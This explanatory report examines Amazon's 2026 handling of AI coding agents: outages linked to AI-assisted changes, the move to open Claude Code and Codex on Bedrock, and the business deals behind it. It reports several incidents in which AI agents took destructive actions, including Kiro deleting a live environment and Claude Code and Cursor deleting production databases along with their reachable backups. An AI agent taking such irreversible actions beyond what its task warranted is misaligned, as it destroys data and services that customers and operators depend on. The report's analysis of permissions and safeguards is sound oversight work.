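Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to the Financial Times. Internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised describe two of them. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents listed Q as one of the triggers. On March 5, a production change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

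The March 5 outage accounts for about 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents. Its reported cause is a missing approval rather than an AI tool, so it is stronger evidence of a problem with Amazon's control over changes than of a problem with AI.

Dave Treadwell, who had co-signed the November memo recommending Kiro, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly retail technology meeting on March 10. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many customers or systems. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI that lacked established safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

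Somebody removed the reference to AI from the first draft before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which saw both versions, as the source for this, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites CNBC. The reason for the deletion is unclear. Managers may have learned that the draft was wrong, or worried about how it would look if it leaked.

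Amazon published its reply on March 11. It denied some of the reported details and did not address others:

| Reported detail | Amazon's March statement |
|---|---|
| AI-written code caused several outages | Denied; no incident involved AI-written code |
| AI tools contributed to a series of incidents | Denied for the recent outages; only one involved an AI tool |
| The outages involved AWS | Denied; they were limited to the retail store's systems |
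| AI-assisted changes now need new approvals | Denied |
| The briefing note cited AI, and somebody removed the reference | Not addressed |
| The two outages cost more than 6 million orders | Not addressed |

Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first assertions, but did not list them.

The briefing note and the denial can both be accurate, because "Gen-AI assisted changes" include more than "AI-written code". For example, an engineer who manually changes a setting on an AI assistant's advice has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. In the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

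Amazon's further claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since by its own account the bad advice came from an AI tool. The engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki page directly, but might have noticed that the page was out of date. An assistant that turns the page into a confident answer can leave out the signs of its age.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

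The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, but at about the same time it tightened its rules with a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that can directly affect shoppers. Treadwell described the requirements as "controlled friction": engineers working on those systems had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks.

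The reported reset covered code changes whether or not AI had helped with them. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while making many AI-assisted changes harder to release. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, a spokesperson denied that senior engineers must approve every AI-assisted change, which fits this reading. Treadwell may have proposed senior sign-off in his email and then settled on the reset, but no published document confirms that.

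### What "user error" leaves out

Amazon's argument about the December interruption is partly right. If the engineer's role had lacked permission to delete the live environment, Kiro could not have deleted it. Narrower permissions would also have stopped a careless person or a faulty script. An investigator would reasonably recommend fixing the permissions first.

The broad role made the deletion possible, but Kiro chose it from among the possible repairs, so both contributed to the outage. A person with the same role might have made the same choice, but an engineer who knows that customers are using a system has an obvious reason to look for another repair first. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Tech Brew that people act with an understanding of the wider environment, whereas an AI will use "whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal. An overly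 broad permission is therefore more dangerous when an agent holds it than when only cautious people do.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. A person watching the screen could not be expected to notice and stop that in time, so a check has to come before the action.

Agents can also increase the number of outages by making more changes. Suppose an engineer makes 5 production changes a day, and 1 change in 10,000 causes an outage. Over 250 working days, that is 1,250 changes and an expected 0.125 outages, or one every eight years. If the same engineer uses agents to make 50 changes a day with the same failure rate, the expected number rises to 1.25 a year. AWS said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but even if each change is no riskier, customers could still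 see ten times as many outages. The additional changes might justify the additional outages in a cost-reporting tool, but probably not in checkout.

Engineers have an incentive to remove Kiro's request for authorisation, the one check that Amazon emphasised. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team, not identified as Amazon's, who turned off the approval prompts in their coding agents because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines held credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to discard them, so the deletions did no harm and the organisation did not treat them as security incidents, but the same set-up could have destroyed real data on another task.

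A default that engineers can switch off is weak protection if they have good reason to switch it off. Calling the result user error is accurate in a narrow sense, but it focuses on the engineer who switched off the prompt rather than the managers who let one person's setting be the last safeguard. Quinn criticizes Amazon more harshly, saying it credits AI when things go well and blames people when they don't. He also says he doesn't consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous or Amazon's outages unusual.

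### Do AI-assisted changes fail more often?

Nobody can tell from a handful of outages whether AI coding tools made them more likely. If most changes at a company involve AI, most of its failed changes will too, even if the tools don't affect the failure rate. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". To compare error rates with and without AI, Amazon would need to count all production changes, record how much AI contributed to each, and track which ones were reversed or led to an incident.

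Several studies of other codebases have done part of this:

- *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but that engineers reverted it only about 0.9 times as often. Existing checks and reviewers seem to have caught most of the extra faults before they did damage.
- In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones, and those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often.
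- *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that might break other software in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. The rate was 5.10% for Claude Code and 2.62% for Codex.

Figures for whole organisations look worse. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI adoption increased both the amount of software teams delivered and the instability of delivery. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per pull request (a proposed set of code changes) rose by 242.7% in the company's 2026 data. Because this is a rate per pull request, a greater number of pull requests can't explain the rise. Pull requests also became 51.3% larger, but if risk rises in proportion to size, that would explain only part of the increase. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering work. Its data show that incidents rose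 as AI use spread, but don't establish that AI caused the rise.

The more favourable studies have a different weakness, because people choose which jobs to give an agent. If they keep the hard ones for themselves, the agent's failure rate will look low. Amazon could reduce this problem by comparing similar-sized changes made to the same system with and without an agent. Better still, it could choose at random which low-risk tasks engineers do with an agent.

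A company could measure ordinary failures fairly quickly. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* gives 4% as the industry benchmark for changes that fail. By a standard statistical calculation, a company would need about 6,700 changes made with AI and 6,700 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. Severe outages are much harder to study because they are rare. If 1 change in 100,000 caused one, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 2.4 million changes of each kind, which Amazon might manage but few other companies could.

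Amazon would also need data on the commands that agents run on live infrastructure and on AI advice that engineers follow by hand, as happened in March. Reverts and failed builds would miss the Cost Explorer interruption, which came from a command that an agent ran. Amazon already writes up its incidents in reports called Corrections of Error, but it has not published a comparison of those failures with the number of AI-assisted and unassisted changes. In October 2026, Terkowitz shared a memo in which Amazon's engineering leaders acknowledged that long-term outcomes are slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends.

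### Approval for the tool or for the action?

Kiro and Q, the AI tools that the reports named in these incidents, were Amazon's own. The special clearance that engineers needed for Claude Code could not have prevented the Cost Explorer interruption, because the tool involved was Kiro, which Amazon recommended. Requiring a second person's approval before anyone deleted a live environment could have prevented it, and would have worked equally well for Kiro, Claude Code or an engineer typing commands.

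Similar accidents have happened with other companies' agents. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site with years of course data, after a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Alexey Grigorev, who was using it, told Nolan that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes and build in safeguards. In April, Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, an incident listed in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). In both cases the agent also deleted the backups it could access. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) explains that the data was recovered from other copies. AWS support still held a copy of Grigorev's database, and PocketOS's hosting provider had its own backups.

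*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated attacks, attributes such failures to the combination of a model's behaviour and the access people give it. On this view, approving a product addresses only part of the risk. A review of Claude Code can establish where it sends data and whether administrators can lock its approval settings, and Kiro should get the same review. But a tool that passes can still do great damage if an engineer runs it under a role with too much access.

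Peer review also has limits. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", and a second reviewer who only clicks "approve" adds little. Review also takes experienced staff's time, and Amazon had just made large job cuts. Giving each agent its own role, with fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it, would protect live systems without requiring a reviewer to check every command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found no controlled comparison of the main ways to contain an agent, so companies still choose between them largely on judgement.

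Amazon's March reset placed 90 days of controls on code changes, whichever tool engineers used, at least for its most important retail systems. If the 90 days began around the March 10 meeting, they ended around June 8. Engineers who got Claude Code in the May rollout would then still have needed two reviewers for a change to checkout, just as with Kiro.

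## What changed in May 2026, and how do the tools run inside Amazon?

In the first week of May 2026, Jim Haughwout told all of Amazon's corporate employees that they could use Claude Code immediately and Codex from May 12. Teams no longer needed to request approval to use Claude Code on production code. Haughwout wrote in a note that Amazon was "expanding the agentic AI tools available to you", according to Tangermann, who cited Business Insider's report.

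Amazon called the change "standardizing" access, nearly the same word Garman had used about Kiro in December. In May, the term meant that everyone got the same right to use several tools.

### The date, the scope and the gaps

Haughwout most likely sent the note between May 4 and May 7. Tangermann wrote that Codex would follow "next week", which points to the week of May 4 because May 12 was a Tuesday. Orosz listed the change in the May 7 newsletter.

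The offer went further than the engineers' request in February, covering corporate employees in finance, marketing and law as well as programmers, though not warehouse workers or drivers. Some employees who write no code could still find a coding agent useful. OpenAI (2026) reported in April that people increasingly used Codex for research, briefs, slide decks and spreadsheets. But someone who doesn't program is less able to judge a command before approving it.

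The published lines of the note cover who may use the tools. They include no spending limit for a person or team, no list of the data that staff may put in a prompt, and nothing about code review. An engineer who wanted to reproduce the discount bug from a real customer's order history would have to check elsewhere whether that was allowed. Amazon already had rules on some of this, such as its 2024 policy on confidential data and the two-reviewer requirement for its most important retail systems, and dropping the approval for one tool would not cancel them.

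### How Codex came to Bedrock

Companies could already run Claude Code on Bedrock in November 2025, so when Amazon permitted the tool in May, it needed no new technology. Codex came to Bedrock later, because until late April OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied OpenAI's most capable models to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The two companies amended the agreement on April 27, and AWS announced OpenAI's models and Codex on Bedrock the next day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's frontier AI models and Codex now available on Amazon Bedrock*. Neowin inferred from the timing that OpenAI and AWS had been preparing for quite a while, which is likely because connecting two systems of this size takes more than a day.

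AWS first offered OpenAI's models and Codex on Bedrock only as a limited preview. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) described this as the first time customers could use OpenAI's frontier models through Bedrock. OpenAI's announcement named GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, but Amazon (2026) told investors a day later that GPT-5.4 was in preview and GPT-5.5 was "coming soon". General availability followed about a month later. AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026), in a copy dated June 2, covers both models and Codex, and lists GPT-5.5 at the price OpenAI charges directly.

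When Amazon marked Codex "Do Not Use" in October 2025, using it with a frontier OpenAI model meant sending Amazon's code to a service outside AWS. By May 12, 2026, Codex could send the code to AWS's Bedrock service instead.

It is unclear whether Amazon's staff got Codex on that day. Tangermann reported that an Amazon spokesperson said Claude Code and Codex were now both "running on AWS", but customers in the preview had been able to run Codex there since April 28, so the remark doesn't establish when employees got it. No published account mentions a delay. If Amazon kept to its plan, its employees got Codex about three weeks before AWS made it generally available to customers, which would have made them early testers of the Bedrock version.

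### One request, from the terminal to the model and back

Amazon has not published details of its internal set-up, but AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI document how customers run the two tools on Bedrock. Amazon's version presumably works in much the same way, perhaps with extra controls.

Suppose the engineer with the discount bug works at Amazon and uses Claude Code. The engineer first signs in through a browser with a company account. The company's identity system confirms who the person is, and a small program on the laptop exchanges that confirmation for temporary AWS credentials. In AWS's guidance, these credentials carry tags that can record details such as the person's email address and team. AWS recommends tying the credentials to a role that can only call models. At this point no code has left the laptop and there is nothing to bill, but AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, can link what the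 engineer does next to a named person.

Claude Code then reads the shopping basket's code and tests from the laptop's disk and assembles the prompt there. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code also saves each session on the laptop in plain text for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume it. Anyone who can read the engineer's files can read these transcripts, including any password that came up during the session.

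Next, Claude Code encrypts the prompt and sends it to Bedrock. One setting makes it use Bedrock instead of Anthropic's own service. Codex has a similar setting, and according to OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock*, requests then bypass the interface OpenAI hosts.

Usage statistics and error reports are off by default on Bedrock, but Claude Code still contacts Anthropic in two small ways. It occasionally asks the user to rate a session and sends Anthropic the score. It may then ask to upload the whole session, which it does only if the user agrees. Claude Code also sends Anthropic the name of any website it is about to open, without the full address or the page's contents, to check it against a list of unsafe sites. A site's name could reveal an unreleased product, but administrators can turn off both the surveys and the check.

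Bedrock checks that the role may use the requested model, runs the model and streams the answer back. The prompt contains the basket's source code, so outsiders might see it at this step, though Anthropic and OpenAI normally do not. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud provider as the processor of data on Bedrock. OpenAI's documentation says that AWS does not share prompts or answers with OpenAI in the usual settings. It also says that AWS operators have no technical means of reading them on Mantle, one of Bedrock's two entry points.

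AWS keeps some of the traffic to look for abuse, and the amount depends on the model. In November 2026, AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* set out these defaults:

| Model | What AWS stores | Who or what may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 models | Traffic that an automatic filter flags, for up to 30 days | Automated checks |
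| Claude Fable 5 and its successors | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated checks, and in some cases AWS staff |

AWS also stores responses from OpenAI's models for 30 days by default so that a program can retrieve them later, though developers can turn this off.

AWS is part of Amazon, so code that stays in AWS also stays in Amazon. The barrier that keeps AWS's operators from reading prompts doesn't stop an engineer's employer from reading them, because any Bedrock customer can turn on invocation logging, which saves every prompt and answer in full. HKU SPACE's copy of AWS's guide also describes reports from Claude Code on lines added and deleted, programming languages, and how often engineers accept its suggestions. AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* explains that Codex can report tokens, tool calls and approvals. Amazon has not said publicly which of these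 records it keeps on its staff.

AWS charges the account linked to the engineer's credentials for input and output tokens. The engineer needs no subscription from Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company bills the employer separately for inference. When the user is an Amazon engineer, the charge is internal to Amazon.

In this case, the model responds with a tool call to run the basket's tests. Bedrock only passes that text back, and Claude Code runs the command on the engineer's laptop if the permission settings allow it. AWS's *Set up OpenAI ChatGPT Codex with LiteLLM on Amazon ECS and Amazon Bedrock* describes the same arrangement for Codex.

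Running the tests uses no tokens, and Bedrock receives nothing about them until the harness adds the result to the next prompt. That result can include data the engineer didn't intend to send. If a failed test prints a customer's address, the address goes to Bedrock with the error message, and into the invocation log if the company keeps one. If a command starts a new server on AWS, AWS bills the account whose credentials the command used, which may not be the account that pays for the model.

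### What running on Bedrock solves

In its 2024 policy, Amazon warned that AI providers might claim rights over what employees typed in. Bedrock removes most of that worry because, in normal use, the model's developer never receives the text. But this protection depends on AWS's terms with each developer, which changed in June 2026 for Anthropic's newest models.

To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and allow human review. AWS announced the requirement with the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the data to detect new kinds of misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that without its neutrality, Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer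 features".

On June 12, three days after the launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export-control directive. The Fable models later returned to Bedrock under different terms. AWS now stores the data, does any human review itself, and shares nothing with Anthropic. It is not public whether Amazon let its own engineers use Fable 5 during those three days. If it did, their code went to Anthropic even though they were using Amazon's cloud.

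Keeping the traffic inside AWS also removes some features. Claude Code has no web search on Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*. Codex loses image generation, voice input and the agents that run in OpenAI's cloud, including the one that reviews code. An Amazon engineer who uses Codex at home with a ChatGPT account may find the work version more limited.

With Bedrock, Amazon's staff also did not have to queue for Anthropic's servers, because Bedrock runs Claude on AWS's machines. In the same issue that listed Amazon's rollout, Orosz described weeks of complaints that Anthropic's model had become "dumber" and that some paying accounts had lost Claude Code. He asked whether Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

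They had to share those machines with AWS's customers, whose demand was growing very fast. Amazon told investors that Bedrock processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined. AWS advises companies to give coding agents a separate account with its own quota, so that heavy use by developers can't slow down live applications. Separate quotas divide the available capacity but don't increase it, and AWS can't sell capacity to customers while Amazon's employees are using it.

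Bedrock can also show who spends the money. AWS acknowledges that without a record of the caller, a company's Bedrock costs appear as a single line on the bill. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced a breakdown by person and team on April 9, a month before the rollout. At first the breakdown covered only the entry point that Claude Code normally uses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint* (2026) announced on August 11 that it also covered Mantle, the entry point in OpenAI's instructions.

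For the first three months after May 12, an ordinary AWS customer could use this feature to see what each engineer spent through Claude Code, but not what the same engineer spent through Codex on Mantle. Amazon may have had better internal records. According to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*, the most detailed breakdown is one daily total for each type of use. A manager could see that an engineer spent $400 on Tuesday, but would need the invocation logs to find out which task the money was spent on.

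### What Bedrock does not prevent

Bedrock cannot check whether an edit is correct, so it would have delivered the model's flawed first repair of the discount bug just as it would the second. AWS sells a filter called Guardrails that can block unwanted content in prompts and answers, but this kind of filter has no information about how the shop's discounts should work.

It doesn't prevent waste either. Anthropic warns that Claude Code on Bedrock now defaults to an Opus model, which costs more per token than Sonnet. A company that keeps the default pays the higher rate even for trivial tasks. Anthropic therefore advises companies to pin model versions centrally before a rollout.

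The company can set spending limits, but it has to build them itself. AWS's guide describes a program that adds up each person's tokens every 15 minutes and sends an alert when someone crosses a threshold. Its sample entry limits one user to a million tokens a month. The model can process about 10 million tokens in a 100-step task, so if the limit counted all of them, cached or not, one such task would use up ten months' allowance. A realistic limit would have to be far higher, and an agent stuck in a loop could still run for 15 minutes before anyone got the alert. For immediate blocking, AWS suggests a gateway, a server between the engineers and Bedrock that can refuse requests. The gateway costs money to run, and if it fails, nobody can use the agent.

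The most serious gap is in permissions. AWS's recommended role allows the harness only to call a model on Bedrock, but it doesn't restrict the commands that the agent runs. Those commands can use any other credentials on the engineer's machine, including ones that can delete a live system. Bedrock would not have stopped the deletion reported in the Cost Explorer interruption.

The model calls and the agent's commands don't always use separate credentials. Claude Code looks for AWS credentials in the standard places on the machine, so both may run under the engineer's usual login, even if that login has broad permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, engineers can name the Bedrock login in Claude Code's own settings file so that it doesn't pass to other programs. Someone still has to narrow the permissions on the login that those programs use.

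## Why did Amazon change its policy?

Amazon has not explained in any detail why it opened Claude Code and Codex to its staff. Haughwout wrote in his note that the purpose was "to help you invent more for customers". After Tangermann's article appeared, a spokesperson said Amazon had "long held there's no one-size-fits-all approach to how our teams innovate". Amazon could have said either in November, so neither explains the change.

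The main remaining evidence of Amazon's reasons is the timing and scope of the decision. Amazon gave all corporate employees access to Claude Code in the first week of May and scheduled their access to Codex for May 12. It ran both tools on Bedrock. No published account of the note mentions Cursor, which employees had also asked for.

### Pressure from engineers

Tangermann describes the change as Amazon giving in to growing calls from employees. The change is consistent with that explanation. Amazon gave engineers general approval to use Claude Code for production code about three months after their complaints became public in February, a plausible time for a large company to review a policy.

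Employee demand doesn't explain the Codex rollout well. The forum thread that about 1,500 employees endorsed was about Claude Code, according to Slashdot. Tangermann writes that employees wanted Codex too, but nobody has published a thread or a count for it. The engineers also weren't asking for the finance and marketing departments to get coding agents. Amazon could have met the engineers' demand by dropping one approval rule for Claude Code.

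Amazon has also held out against larger protests. It kept its return-to-office order after thousands of employees signed a petition against it in 2023. The sales engineers who had to sell Claude Code were a smaller group, but they had more leverage because their complaint was about revenue.

### Better tools

Perhaps Amazon's managers concluded that the outside tools were better than Kiro. If so, they would likely have allowed the best tools, whoever made them, once the gap grew too large. But this doesn't explain why the policy changed in the particular week it did, since many engineers already preferred Claude Code in February.

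Some employees thought Kiro was poor. In March, a New York developer whom The Guardian calls Dina said that it often hallucinated and produced flawed code, which she had to fix or throw away. But she was comparing Kiro with writing the code herself, not with Claude Code. Kiro relied largely on Claude models, so Claude Code would probably have made some of the same errors.

Amazon told investors in late April that the number of developers using Kiro had more than doubled in a quarter and that use by business customers had grown nearly tenfold. Growth from a small base is weak evidence of quality, but it makes it less likely that managers saw Kiro as a failure. Amazon may even have changed its policy because Kiro was doing well. Orosz thinks Amazon restricted other tools to improve Kiro, and if so, it could relax those restrictions once Kiro had enough users and feedback. The announcement alone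 may therefore not show whether Kiro was failing or succeeding.

Codex may have improved too. Amazon's assessment of it ended in October 2025, and OpenAI released stronger models over the following months. Amazon has not published a second assessment. If quality were the only reason for the change, it would be a coincidence that Claude Code and Codex both came from companies that Amazon had invested in and whose models AWS sold.

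### The deals with Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon made two very large deals in the ten weeks before the rollout. The companies' own announcements give these terms:

| | OpenAI, February 27, 2026 | Anthropic, April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New investment by Amazon | $50 billion: $15 billion first, $35 billion when certain conditions are met | Up to $25 billion: $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones |
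| Spending on AWS | $100 billion over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion agreement | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Computing capacity | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI (2026) and the Anthropic figures from Anthropic (2026). Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, so the April deal could bring its total to $33 billion. It had invested $18 billion by June 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

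Anthropic's $100 billion commitment to "AWS technologies" covers more than Trainium chips. Amazon's announcement lists several generations of Trainium and tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing gives a firmer figure of at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes.

### How an investment returns as cloud revenue

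Amazon pays Anthropic the first $5 billion in return for shares, so it has exchanged cash for an asset and records no expense. Anthropic can then spend the cash on AWS computers, and AWS records the payments as sales. If Anthropic spends all of it this way, Amazon has $5 billion of cloud revenue and still owns the shares.

Amazon does pay something for the shares, because AWS has to buy chips and electricity to serve Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS made $14.2 billion of operating income on $37.6 billion of sales, a margin of about 38%. At that margin, $5 billion of sales costs AWS about $3.1 billion to serve, so Amazon has in effect paid about $3.1 billion for $5 billion of shares. The margin on AI computing may be quite different from the AWS average.

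The arrangement can make demand for AWS look stronger than it is, since Amazon has supplied some of the buyer's money. It also concentrates risk, because if Anthropic's customers left, AWS would lose sales at the same time as Amazon's stake in Anthropic lost value.

The Miami Herald describes the Anthropic deal as recirculating a large share of any capital the startup raises. But Amazon's money can cover only part of the spending. Its new $25 billion investment in Anthropic is at most a quarter of Anthropic's $100 billion AWS commitment, and its $50 billion investment in OpenAI is about 36% of OpenAI's $138 billion commitment. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by April, and its AWS commitment averages $10 billion a year, so its customers could plausibly pay for much of it.

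### Did the deals open the door?

If financial ties drove the policy, Amazon should have given employees access to tools from companies it part-owned soon after the deals, and before tools from companies like Cursor. This is roughly what happened, with the Anthropic announcement coming about two weeks before Haughwout's note.

Owning a large stake in Anthropic didn't stop Amazon from restricting Claude Code. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it imposed the restriction, and its stake was worth more than $60 billion when the engineers complained in February. Fortune (2026) reports a value of $74.2 billion, based on an April filing. In the first quarter, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, more than AWS's operating income for the quarter.

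Amazon's own use of Claude Code would also have added little to the value of that stake. Suppose 50,000 engineers each used $200 worth a month. That comes to $120 million a year, or 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in April, even if Anthropic received all of it. Some of the spending would only replace Claude use through Kiro.

Neither deal, as announced, required Amazon's employees to use the partner's coding agent. OpenAI agreed to develop custom models for Amazon's developers, but those were for customer-facing applications. The conditions on the later payments are not public and could cover internal use, though nothing published suggests they do.

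Amazon's financial ties explain its change on Codex better than its change on Claude Code. When Amazon marked Codex "Do Not Use" in October 2025, it had no reported stake in OpenAI. By the end of February, it had agreed to invest $50 billion in the company, which made a ban on OpenAI's coding tool awkward. But Amazon announced that it would lift the ban more than two months after that deal, so the investment was probably not enough by itself to change the policy.

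### Codex comes to AWS

When Amazon invested in OpenAI in February, an agreement with Microsoft still kept OpenAI's best models off AWS. OpenAI and Microsoft had already dropped their general exclusivity clause, but Microsoft remained the only cloud provider that could offer OpenAI's programming interface, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A coding agent needs this interface to call the model. An amendment to the agreement on April 27 ended that restriction, although Microsoft (2026) said OpenAI's products would normally still ship first on Azure.

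AWS put Codex into preview the next day, and Amazon's date for its own employees came two weeks later. That timing would fit if Amazon had been waiting until it could run Codex on its own cloud, which would also explain why the February investment did not immediately change the policy. The spokesperson Tangermann quotes nearly gave this reason, saying that Amazon was adding tools "now" that Claude Code and Codex both ran on AWS.

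The "now" is misleading for Claude Code. AWS's customers could already run it on Bedrock in the month of the memo, according to HKU SPACE's copy of the AWS guide, so Amazon could have opened it to everyone then, or in February, on the same technical terms.

The arrival of Codex may still have affected Claude Code indirectly. If Amazon had opened only Codex, its engineers could have freely used a tool it had recently prohibited but would still have needed clearance for Claude Code, which Amazon's own guidance had described as passing security and legal review. That would have been hard to defend to the people who had complained in February. Amazon avoided this problem by opening both tools in one note. This is an inference from the dates, and no published document confirms it.

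### Using what AWS sells

Amazon may also have wanted its employees to know and vouch for the products that AWS sells. If so, it would be expected to give employees access to those products and no others, at about the time AWS began selling them, and to include sales and marketing staff as well as engineers. The May rollout fits this explanation for both tools except in the timing for Claude Code, which AWS was already selling access to when Amazon restricted employees' use of it.

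AWS had good reason to promote Codex. In February, Jassy said in Amazon's press release that "lots of developers and companies" were eager to run services on OpenAI's models through AWS. AWS also lets customers count Codex use towards their existing cloud spending commitments, so they can try it without finding a new budget. Codex was in preview, and Amazon's large corporate staff could help find its faults. DeSantis and Treadwell had made the same argument for Kiro in November.

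AWS faces a different problem with Claude. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer who doubts AWS's version can buy the same model from a competitor. Cloud marketplaces have also become important to Anthropic, bringing in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. AWS has an advantage over the other two sellers if it can tell customers that its own engineers use Claude through AWS.

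Customers were buying Claude from AWS in large numbers even while Amazon restricted Claude Code internally. More than 100,000 customers ran Claude models on Bedrock by April, and total customer spending on Bedrock grew 170% in the first quarter. Those figures cover far more than coding, so AWS may have lost some Claude Code sales that they don't show. Still, they suggest that the restriction embarrassed Amazon more than it hurt its business.

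### The likeliest explanation

Codex's arrival on Bedrock probably determined the rollout date. Amazon had prohibited the tool for half a year, then planned to give it to all corporate staff two weeks after AWS began offering it. Its investment in OpenAI and its wish to sell Codex gave Amazon reasons to move quickly once it could.

Amazon's reason for allowing Claude Code is less certain. Engineers had been asking for it, AWS was already selling it, and the technical means to provide it had existed for months. Any of these could have justified allowing it earlier, so something else must have prompted the decision in May. The most plausible explanation is that Amazon needed to treat the two tools alike because the engineers' complaints made unequal treatment hard to justify.

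Further evidence could change this judgement. If Amazon had already decided in March to drop the clearance for Claude Code, the engineers' pressure would deserve more credit. If Amazon later approved Cursor on equal terms without owning a stake in it or selling it through AWS, the quality of the tools would look more important than Amazon's commercial interests.

### Was it a reversal?

Tangermann wrote that Amazon was "throwing in the towel" and took the rollout as a sign that Kiro "isn't up to snuff". He also called it "not a complete capitulation", because Claude Code and Codex would run on Bedrock. Amazon's spokesperson presented the decision as a continuation of what the company had "long held".

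Amazon's account is hard to reconcile with Garman's statement to customers in December that all of Amazon had standardised on Kiro. It fits better with the exceptions process and the promise in the memo to keep supporting existing tools. But in April engineers needed special clearance to use Claude Code on the checkout page, which doesn't fit well with the policy the spokesperson described.

Amazon reversed its rules on access. Codex went from "Do Not Use" to a tool for every corporate employee in about seven months, and Claude Code no longer needed clearance for use on production code. Amazon also abandoned the memo's plan not to support additional third-party tools when it added Codex.

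Amazon did not reverse its commitment to Kiro. The published lines of Haughwout's note don't withdraw the recommendation, and the spokesperson mentioned Kiro before the other two tools. In December, LeMagIT's *Harnais IA : chez AWS, Kiro passe en mode collaboratif* (2026) reported that AWS was still trying to prove that its harness was at least as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

"Surrender" is also an incomplete description because Amazon kept some control over how its engineers used outside tools. In November it wanted them to use its own harness. In May it let them choose among three, but it supplied Claude Code and Codex through its own cloud, where AWS runs the models and controls access to them. The published terms of the rollout did not give engineers access to Claude Code through Anthropic's own service, which has the web search that Bedrock lacks.

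## Did engineers leave Kiro?

When Amazon opened Claude Code and Codex to its staff in May 2026, a spokesperson told Business Insider that its teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers had adopted it. Both statements describe the preceding months, when access to the other tools was restricted, so they can't show whether engineers left Kiro once they could choose freely.

### What 83% adoption means

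Amazon did not say how much use counts as adoption. If any use counts, an engineer who opened Kiro once and did everything else in Claude Code would be among the 83%.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each give coding agents 100 tasks a month, 10,000 in all, and 83 of them have adopted Kiro. Kiro's share of the work depends on how much those 83 use it:

| What each of the 83 adopters does | Tasks done in Kiro | Kiro's share of all tasks |
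|---|---|---|
| One task in Kiro, 99 in Claude Code | 83 | 0.83% |
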